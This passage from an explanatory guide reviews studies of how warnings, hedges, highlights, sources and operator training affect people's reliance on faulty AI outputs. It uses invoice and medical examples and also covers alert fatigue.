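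People who grow more suspicious of AI in general may still accept a particular falsehood. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 US adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case, generated with an early version of ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the wealthy eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the theory. Those who had read an unrelated article agreed less, which gave the researchers a baseline for measuring the misleading article's influence.

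Some participants saw the same standard ChatGPT disclaimer that the medical students had read, placed after the article. The disclaimer did not significantly change their trust in AI-generated information or the article's influence on them. Others read a 174-word passage before the article, which explained that AI systems reproduce human biases and can make false claims. They trusted AI-generated information less afterwards, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the passage. The banner about sycophantic chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also lowered trust without reliably changing what people concluded.

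In a second experiment with 620 people, the misleading article contained seven arguments with invented experts and statistics. This time the passage beforehand was longer and also described how AI tools invent evidence, including quotes and research studies. It was more specific than a general warning because it named a kind of error, but it didn't point to any sentence in the article. Trust fell again, and the article's influence may have fallen slightly, but the effect on influence was not statistically significant (0.25 standard deviations, p = 0.071).

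Another group read a 77-word correction after the article. According to the correction, fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and critics say the theory mostly benefits the wealthy. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence, by 0.36 standard deviations. But it was not significantly more effective than the passage about AI, so the experiment doesn't establish that specific text works better than general text. Participants who read both texts were the least influenced, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

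Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the general passage became suspicious but didn't know enough about economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The correction supplied some of that knowledge. A failure prediction comes before anyone has checked the output, so it can't do quite the same, but it can tell the reader what to look up. The result for the combined texts is also a reason to consider using both kinds of warning. A general explanation of why AI systems invent sources may help people take a specific prediction about a source seriously.

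Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they review. One such warning, a disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested in 2025, reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. The mixed results make sense if a general warning helps mainly when the operator can already find the error. Anyone could compare the AI's recommendation with the colors in the picture, but the medical students had no way to settle their cases, and few readers could have spotted the flaws in the economic arguments. This is only an inference from separate studies, none of which made the errors easy to find for some participants and hard for others. Even in the easiest task, the benefit nearly disappeared in the second attempt.

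### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots now give medical disclaimers, one kind of general warning, much less often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer when the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

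The researchers also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Weighting the four 2025 models equally would give an average of about 10%, which is still a decline, but a smaller one.

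Even when disclaimers were common, they were a poor guide to where a mistake would do harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health and in 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. Disclaimers matched risk better for images, where models added them more often to high-risk cases, such as mammograms with highly suspicious findings.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning, and studies that define warnings more broadly reach different results. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. The models recommended consulting a medical professional in 97% of their 908 answers, and did so more insistently as the cases became more urgent. However, the researchers had selected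 questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom a referral is the natural reply. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its agreement with two doctors was only moderate to substantial.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about low back pain, reports health disclaimers in 83% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer and in none of the image answers. Medical warnings have therefore not disappeared. Answers still refer people to a doctor, but they rarely state any more that the model is unqualified, at least in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

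For a patient, "see a doctor" is more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it is an instruction. But a referral that comes with 97% of answers can't help anyone tell a sound answer from a faulty one. Sharma and colleagues want every medical output to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. None of these studies measured what patients did with the answers, and the experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect much from a disclaimer on everything. Adapting the text to the likely error is more promising. A parent asking about a painkiller could act on "This dose may be the adult one. Compare it with the table for your child's weight on the package."

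### Describing the cases an AI gets wrong

Cabrera and colleagues ran the best-known test of more specific statements, with 225 online workers. Each worker did one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. For each task, the researchers assigned 25 people to work without AI, 25 to see the AI's answers, and 25 to see the answers plus descriptions of the AI's weak spots.

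The descriptions covered 10 of the 30 items, five from each of two types of case. The mock AI was 40% accurate on one type, 20% on the other, and 95% on the remaining 20 items. Only the third group saw the descriptions. In the hotel task, a description gave the AI's accuracy for the type of review it covered. In the other two tasks, it could instead give the rate at which the AI confused two classes.

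Both groups with AI had also read that it was 90% accurate overall, but its accuracy in the experiment was 73%. One group received only this general statement, while the other also received specific ones. The comparison therefore resembles the choice a developer faces, although the general statement here was falsely reassuring.

| Task | Types of case with a description | Overall accuracy with descriptions, compared with no AI | Accuracy on described cases, compared with the AI's answers alone |
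|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% interval 6 to 22) | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Cactus and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) | Higher for the woodpeckers only |

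In two of the three tasks, people who saw descriptions with the AI's answers were more accurate overall than people without AI, but that difference includes the help they got from the AI itself. A fairer comparison is with people who saw the AI's answers alone, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups in any task. Each group had about 23 people after exclusions, and the intervals extend roughly 8 points either way, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. For a single type of case, with five items per person, it could easily have missed even a ten-point gain.

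In the hotel task, the whole overall gain came from the 20 reviews without a description, although Cabrera and colleagues had expected it to come from people correcting the AI on the described cases. On those 20 reviews, people who saw descriptions on other reviews were about 20 points more accurate than people without AI, which averages to about 14 points over all 30 reviews. People who saw only the AI's answers gained about 13 points on the same 20 reviews, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the descriptions. The researchers think the descriptions made the AI look more dependable on the other reviews because they confined its errors to a few recognizable groups.

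In the woodpecker task, descriptions of specific failures changed people's decisions but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, a general warning changed trust but not the influence of a particular falsehood. A survey question about trust is therefore a poor way to find out whether either kind of statement works.

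Later accounts of this study tend to be more favorable than its results. Blanchard and colleagues, for example, write that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains. In the satellite task nothing improved overall, and people corrected more of the AI's errors on only one of the six types of case with a description. The study also did not measure verification. The researchers recorded the time people spent on each item, which might have indicated checking, but the times were too erratic to use. Cabrera and colleagues themselves call the correction of errors inconsistent.

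The woodpecker result is probably not a fluke of testing several types of case. The difference among the three groups had a p-value of 0.002, which is still significant after correcting for six comparisons. But the result rests on a few dozen people judging five pictures each.

### What makes a named failure usable

The mock AI was only 20% accurate on the woodpeckers and on hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and people who saw descriptions in either task learned that it was usually wrong there. With the woodpeckers, they could use that knowledge to correct it. The AI confused two species, so people who doubted its answer knew which other species to consider, and they could check the picture. A red-headed woodpecker has an entirely red head, while a red-bellied one has a pale face. People who worked without AI did better on these birds than people who saw its answers. Participants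 could therefore tell the species apart, but they apparently stopped looking closely once the AI had named one, and the description got them to look again.

The hotel reviews also left only one alternative to the AI's answer, since each review was either genuine or fake. But without AI, participants were right only 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Someone told that the AI is probably wrong about a review may reread it and still find no evidence for the other answer. They would then have to override the AI based on the accuracy figure alone, which few people seem to have done.

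Reversing the AI's answer on every described review and copying it on the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. Copying every answer would have given 73%, and all three groups in this task scored below that. Participants with descriptions did improve by about 0.6 percentage points per review, so some may have been learning how to use the figures. But if the best response to a flag is always to reverse the answer, the developer can have the software do that instead of leaving it to the operator.

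The descriptions were unnecessary in the satellite task. People classified about 90% of the images correctly without help, and Cabrera and colleagues believe participants noticed the AI's mistakes on the weak spots without prompting. Naming an obvious error takes up people's attention without telling them anything new.

A named failure is most useful when operators could find the right answer but don't look for it once they have seen the AI's. A developer can test for this before writing any predictions by collecting outputs with a known type of error and giving the underlying cases to two groups of operators, one with the AI's answer and one without it. If both groups do well, the prediction is unnecessary. If both do badly, operators will need a document to compare with or a colleague who knows the subject, as well as the prediction. A prediction is most worth writing when operators do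 well alone and badly with the AI's answer, as happened with the woodpeckers.

This test can't explain why, in the bird task, the descriptions of the wrens did not significantly improve accuracy, although they had the same form and also concerned two species that the AI confused. The AI made fewer errors on the wrens (three in five, against four in five on the woodpeckers), which left less to correct, and the two wren species may have been harder for beginners to tell apart. The groups were small, so the result could also be due to chance.

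Operators must also be able to recognize the cases that a prediction covers. Cabrera and colleagues handled this by showing each description on the items it applied to. A developer may instead list known weaknesses in a manual or a training session, and the operator then has to remember them and match them to the output on the screen. Operators can do this for a weakness such as "reviews with more than three exclamation marks", but not for a group that only a program can identify, like the 259 final groups in the decision tree that Behzad and colleagues trained. For such groups, the program has to attach the statement to the output.

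For the invoice system from earlier, the warning "Dates are 80% accurate on this type of invoice" would have the same weakness as the hotel descriptions. A more usable warning is "The system often reads a handwritten 1 as a 7. If the date contains a 7, compare it with the scan." The operator can see at once whether the date contains a 7 and knows which digit to check against the scan.

A developer who knows only that the system gets a few percent of invoices wrong, with no visible pattern, can't honestly write anything more specific than a general warning. The warning is still worth including, since it takes almost no effort to add and may help a little where the scan is already on the screen. But the developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard when deciding how many invoices someone needs to check.

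## Wording the statement and placing it in the work

Suppose an AI system has copied a stack of invoices into a payment report, and the report ends with the caveat "This report may contain errors. Please verify important information." A developer who has measured the system's errors could replace the caveat with this:

> The due date in row 14 may be a year too early. About 3 in 10 dates with this warning have been wrong. If this one is wrong, the report includes a $1,200 late fee that you don't owe. You can check the date against the one printed on invoice 2207.

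| Part | In the example | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Row 14, due date | Directs the operator to the suspect entry | Experiments, provided the marks fall on real errors |
| Failure | A year too early | Helps the operator recognize the error | Mixed experimental results |
| Likelihood | About 3 in 10 | Helps the operator decide whether to check | Experiments on expressing doubt; reasoning for the exact figure |
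| Cost | A $1,200 late fee | Helps with the same decision, and identifies another figure to correct | Reasoning |
| Cheapest check | Compare with invoice 2207 | Gives the operator something independent to compare | Mostly reasoning, with some evidence from studies of sources |

Each experiment tested only one or two of these parts, so the case for combining all five also rests on reasoning.

The likelihood and cost of an error are most useful when stated together. With a 30% chance of a $1,200 error, skipping a check that takes about a minute costs $360 on average. If the error would cost $2, an operator with a long queue could reasonably skip the check. Operators can't make this comparison from the word "may", which fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% one. Mentioning the fee should also make an operator who corrects the date less likely to leave the fee in place.

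Even a quick check has to be able to reveal the error. Comparing row 14 with the AI's own summary would be quicker than opening the invoice, but the summary probably repeats the wrong date. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a position paper without an experiment, Lumbroso (2026) makes the related argument that AI agents should accompany every important choice with the condition under which they would have chosen differently, in a form that someone else can test. In one of the paper's examples, a written recommendation to turn a software option off by default assumed that the option was on. The recommendation was withdrawn after a collaborator looked at the code and found that the option had been off since 2022.

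Lumbroso also points out that people can understand a reason without being able to verify it. The check therefore has to be one the operator can do. For example, an accounts clerk can compare two dates but can't inspect the software that reads the scans.

### Saying how likely an error is

Chatbots often express doubt in words instead of numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two ways of doing so with 404 US online workers, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

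| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with AI answers without hedges. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Comparisons within each group suggest a larger effect for impersonal hedges. Agreement was 13.8 percentage points lower on answers with an impersonal hedge than on the same group's other answers, and 6.1 points lower with a first-person hedge. The wording did affect people's willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. This evidence gives developers no strong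 reason to prefer first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure".

The hedges seem to have prompted some checking. Participants who were shown first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. The hedges therefore worked like sham predictions. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered that share from 92.2% to 89.2%. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is then

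change = 8.4 × share of hedged answers that are wrong − 3.0 × share that are right

First-person hedges raise accuracy only if more than 26% of the hedged answers are wrong, and impersonal hedges only if more than 43% are. In the experiment, 50% were wrong, so even random hedges helped. With an AI that gets one answer in ten wrong, random hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 2 points in the first person and 9 points in the impersonal form. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are too rough to use as thresholds, but they show that a developer can't expect the same benefit from hedges on a more accurate system unless the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers.

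Some direct evidence supports matching stated confidence to real accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and others with a music-recommendation chatbot, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. For a failure prediction, the simplest accurate signal is a count of how often earlier warnings of the same kind were right. It probably matters little whether the figure counts errors or successes, since Vicente and Matute found a small difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct".

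A hedge also leaves people to guess why the AI is unsure. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to limits of the AI, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. A developer who knows the real reason can state it, so the operator knows to get a better scan if the scan is smudged, or to check the 7s if the system confuses 1 with 7.

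### Marking the suspect place

A highlight marks the location of a possible error but doesn't describe the failure. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 US online workers to compare pairs of SUVs using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. The workers had to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. The tool was mostly reliable for the first two pairs. For the third, its first answer often gave the better car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made that car look worse.

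On the third pair, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting, 53% when numbers the model had generated with low probability appeared in red, and 58% when the other numbers also appeared in green. All three groups did about equally well on the first two pairs, so the highlighting did not obviously make people reject correct answers.

The participants' questions to the tool suggest why. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second pair, and 15 of 31 did on the third. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did on each pair. So people with highlighting checked more often mainly when the answer was wrong.

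However, the experiment made checking unusually easy. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so asking again usually produced the right figure. A real system may repeat its mistake when asked again. Even with checking this easy, more than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong car. Nobody tested a statement such as "The cargo figure may be for the seats up. Look for the figure with the seats folded", which might have helped them.

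Highlights help less when they fall on correct material. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers each did three short tasks, starting from flawed code by OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. One task had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked code that Codex had generated with low probability, which included many correct words. In the remaining task, they marked code that at least four of six other programmers had changed when fixing the same program.

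| | No highlights | Low-probability code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on low-probability code. The differences in tests passed were not significant, though many people ran out of time, which makes the results harder to interpret. Highlighting likely edits changed what people edited. Programmers changed or removed 65% of that code when it was highlighted and 47% when it was not. For low-probability code, the figures were 26% and 23%.

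These likely-edit highlights are close to the best a developer could hope for, since six people had already repaired the same code. Yet participants rated their usefulness as neutral, 3.9 out of 7. One didn't know whether to delete the highlighted code or add to it, and another wanted to see an explanation when hovering over it. These comments are a reason to name the failure as well as its location. The woodpecker result from Cabrera and colleagues, where people knew which two species the AI confused, also supports this.

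Highlighting the evidence for an answer has a different effect. In *HoT* (2025), people judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, and they were more likely to accept the answers. Operators therefore need to see at a glance whether a color means "check this" or "this supports the answer".

### Less overreliance or less reliance

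A warning can reduce overreliance by making people ignore the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how 400 US online workers responded to both good and bad advice. Each person answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After giving an answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could change their answer. The researchers selected the advice so that about half of it was good.

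One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with low-probability words highlighted. The last group saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. In the jar task, any move toward the advice counts as following it.

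| Task | Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| LSAT | Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| LSAT | Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars | Plain | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Jars | Disclaimer | 91% | 78% | 13 points |
| Jars | Highlighting | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
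| Jars | Implicit answer | 67% | 57% | 10 points |

In the jar task, the implicit answer reduced overreliance by 28 points, but people also followed good advice 24 points less often, so they became only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. With an AI that gives good advice nine times in ten, the same changes would be harmful. Out of 100 pieces of advice, people would reject about 3 more bad ones and about 22 more good ones.

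Highlighting had a similar effect in the LSAT task. Reliance on bad advice fell by 18 points and reliance on good advice fell by 14, though the second drop was not significant. The highlights marked words the model had generated with low probability, but an unlikely word in an argument is not necessarily a logical mistake. Participants also had no independent source to check against.

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only form that significantly improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues tested this ratio twelve times, once for each of the three forms in the LSAT task and three times for each in the jar task, using different definitions of "following". No other result was significant, so this one could easily be due to chance. None of the forms significantly changed overall performance in either task.

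### Giving explanations and sources

An explanation of the answer may not help operators find errors, though developers might expect it to. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and in 9 of those cases the participant's final answer agreed with it. Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

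Sources were more useful. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times. These counts don't give a reliable success rate because the group was small and participants chose when to check.

The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which each participant saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, with or without explanations and links to sources. According to Lumbroso's summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

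If an output contradicts itself, a failure prediction can quote the two conflicting parts. One participant in the small study noticed that ChatGPT had first given 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, and found the right answer after three more rounds of questions. A longer explanation of why ChatGPT chose 2006 might only have made that date more convincing.

A link doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the source. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles in the list. A developer can make the check easier by linking to the page with the relevant date instead of the first page of a long file.

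### Teaching operators before they start

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, compared statements taught in training with statements shown beside the output. Their program looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. The descriptions became rules, such as ignoring the AI on highways at night. Some participants learned the rules in a training session by trying an example, getting feedback, and then reading the rule. Others saw the relevant rule beside each output. All groups also read general information about the AI's performance.

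| Average accuracy | Finding traffic lights in blurred photos | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers, no rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Rules taught in training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Rules beside the output | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the training in the traffic-light task led to significantly higher accuracy than having no rules. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that showing the rules beside the output is not useful, but in that task the difference from training was only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. Training had a clearer advantage in speed. People who had learned the rules in advance took 5.9 seconds per photo, compared with 8.7 seconds for those who saw the rules beside the photos without training.

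On the multiple-choice questions, training had no effect. Accuracy was about five points lower when rules appeared beside the output, but the difference was not significant. The quality of the rules may partly explain these results. In one example, participants read that the AI was often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations", which is so broad that it is hardly better than a general warning.

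The traffic-light task also included a group that practiced on examples and got feedback but never read any rules. Its accuracy was 80.4%, between the no-rules and full-training groups, and not significantly different from the no-rules group. Experiencing the AI's failures may therefore be less effective than both experiencing them and learning the pattern. The comparison is inconclusive because the difference was small and a different program had chosen the practice cases.

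Practice with failures can also make people rely too little on the AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise. They judged whether the AI's advice on eight other reviews was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as evidence, and got feedback. The AI was wrong on four of the eight.

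| Groups that did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People followed good advice less often and got no better at rejecting bad advice. The drop in accuracy was significant, but He and colleagues found no significant difference in how reliance changed across the four groups, including the one without the exercise. The average session lasted 51 minutes, so fatigue may explain part of the decline.

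The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people reluctant to rely on it. In the group that saw the worst examples first, willingness to switch to a correct answer fell from 43% to 29%. Participants also underestimated the AI from the start, guessing that it was right on about 6 of the first 10 reviews when it was right on 8. An organization that trains operators on selected failures should therefore tell them that it chose those cases deliberately and how often the system fails in ordinary work.

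### Placing the statement around the output

Training can prepare operators for recurring failures, but not for a failure specific to one output, such as an error in row 14 of today's report. A developer can warn of that kind of failure with a notice before the output, a mark inside it or a note after it, but none of these studies tested the same failure prediction in all three positions.

Operators who read a notice before the output haven't yet formed an opinion, but they also can't yet look at the suspect row. This placement makes most sense for a problem that affects the whole report, such as a missing page in the scan. Spearing and colleagues placed text both before and after an article, but the texts differed in content, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of placement alone.

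A mark inside the output appears where the operator needs it, and this position has the best experimental support, from the SUV experiment. The mark could disappear when someone copies the row into another program. Storing the warning with the data would prevent that.

A note after the output can list all the flagged entries, which helps a reviewer plan the work. It can also cover omissions, such as an invoice the system left out, which can't be marked in the output itself. But an operator may approve the payment before reading the note. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer placed after the advice and found no clear benefit beyond one result on the LSAT questions.

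### Requiring a step before acceptance

The developer can also require the operator to do something else before accepting an output. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance. However, participants preferred and trusted designs that didn't force them to do this.

Answering before seeing the advice does not protect people who can't tell which answer is right. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had to answer first, and when the advice was plain, they still followed bad LSAT advice in 56% of the cases where it differed from their own answer.

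For the invoice, the software could require the operator to type the due date from the scan before it shows the AI's date, then compare the two. A box labeled "I have checked this" is a weaker requirement, because people can tick it without opening the invoice.

In the earlier example with 1,000 reports, the reviewer checked 160 of the 200 flagged reports and found 38.4 errors. If the software required a check of all 200, and the reviewer still caught 80% of the errors, the total would rise to 48, which is about ten more errors for 40 more checks.

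For the payment report, a reasonable starting point is to mark row 14, put the predicted failure and the check beside it, and require a comparison only where a mistake would be expensive. This is a judgment based on separate studies, since nobody has tested that combination.

| Choice | Evidence | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Express doubt in words | Random hedges reduced agreement and, in the first person, raised accuracy when half the answers were wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Lower accuracy when the answer is right; less willingness to use the system with first-person hedges |
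| State a measured likelihood | Accurate confidence signals helped in one experiment with a music chatbot; no test of a figure such as "3 in 10" in a failure prediction | Needs a record of past errors |
| Highlight the suspect place | Doubled accuracy on a difficult comparison (Spatharioti and colleagues); faster coding with highlights on likely edits than on low-probability code (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*) | Distracts people when it falls on correct material; doesn't tell them what to do |
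| Link to a source | Helped people tell right answers from wrong ones (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | People often don't open the link |
| Withhold the final answer | Reduced reliance on bad advice, and on good advice in the jar task (Bo and colleagues) | Takes much longer; people reject good advice |
| Teach rules in training | Higher accuracy in one of two tasks (Mozannar and colleagues) | Training time; covers only recurring failures |
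| Practice on selected failures | No improvement in appropriate reliance (He and colleagues) | May make people reject good advice |
| Put a notice before the output or a note after it | Mixed results for general warnings; no direct comparison for failure predictions | Operators see it too early to look at the entry, or after they have decided |
| Require a step before acceptance | Deciding first reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos | Takes time on every output it covers; people like it less |

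## Keeping operators from ignoring the statements

In the example with 1,000 reports, the reviewer found 41.6 errors with flags on 200 reports, because they checked 80% of the flagged ones. Suppose that after a few months the reviewer checks only 40% of them. The reviewer then finds 19.2 errors in those 80 checks and still finds 3.2 in the 80 checks of unflagged reports. The total is 22.4 errors from 160 checks, fewer than the 24 that the reviewer found in 300 random checks without flags.

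The flags are as accurate as before, but the reviewer now makes too few checks. The reviewer still finds more errors per check with flags than without them, since 160 random checks would have found only 12.8 errors. With these figures, a reviewer who checks less than about 43% of the flagged reports finds fewer errors than with the 300 random checks.

Operators may stop acting on a statement because it is too long, they have seen it too often, it is usually wrong, or they don't have time to do the check. A review tool's logs can help a developer identify the cause and avoid the wrong remedy, such as shortening a warning that people ignore because it is usually false.

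| Reason | What the logs would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | Reading time hardly rises with length; operators check the first failure listed but not the later ones | Cut the statement |
| Repeated | Each operator dismisses the statement faster every time and checks less, with some recovery after a break | Show it less often, or change its appearance |
| Usually wrong | Checks become rarer after checks that found nothing, mainly for the least accurate kinds of flag | Flag only likelier errors |
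| Check too expensive | Operators read the statement but don't open the source; quick checks continue while long ones stop | Make the check quicker, or flag less |

These signs are inferred from the reasons themselves, and a statement that is both repetitive and usually wrong will produce a mixture of them. The most useful single figure is checks per flag, the share of flagged outputs for which the operator opened the independent source. Elapsed time is less reliable because an operator can leave a page open without reading it.

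A low response rate can be reasonable. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in prescribing software. Many of those overrides are justified. The developer therefore needs to know how often operators ignore correct flags.

### Seeing the same warning again

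People start paying less attention to a warning after seeing it once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tracked the eye movements of 15 people during five daily scans. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. It declined more slowly for warnings whose color, symbol or animation changed.

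People could look less at a warning and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. Over 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students knew they had to refuse any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed its appearance each time for the other 47. The share of dangerous apps that students refused fell from 87% to 55% with the constant design and from 87% to 76% with the changing one.

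The permissions listed in the warning differed from app to app in both groups. The students who saw the constant design became careless even though the text changed. People may become careless about failure predictions in the same way if the predictions always appear in the same gray box, even when one is about row 14 today and another is about row 9 tomorrow.

Other factors besides repetition probably contributed to the decline. Only 37% of the warnings listed a dangerous permission, and nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may also have learned that they could ignore the warnings without consequences. This can't explain the difference between the two groups, though, because it was true of both.

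Ancker and colleagues used medical records to study another kind of repetition, where the same alert comes back for the same patient. From 2010 to 2013, the 112 primary-care clinicians they studied in and around New York received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines. Clinicians accepted about 30% fewer reminders for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance was also about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw per year made no difference.

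The researchers conclude that repeated and uninformative alerts overload people. But ignoring reminders may also cause some of the repetition, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to come up again at the patient's next visit.

The same researchers found no steady decline in acceptance of six newly introduced reminders, but they cite a clinical trial recruitment alert whose response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At two large medical centers, overrides of drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. A type of alert can therefore stay effective for months, but developers can't count on it. Repeated warnings about the same case are the easiest to remove. If an accounts clerk has checked the date in row 14 against the invoice and found it correct, the warning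 shouldn't return in the next version of the report.

Other messages on the screen can also affect whether operators respond to a failure prediction. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had become used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to respond to them, reduced this effect. A failure prediction should therefore look different from routine notifications, such as the message that a file has been saved.

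### Warnings that are usually wrong

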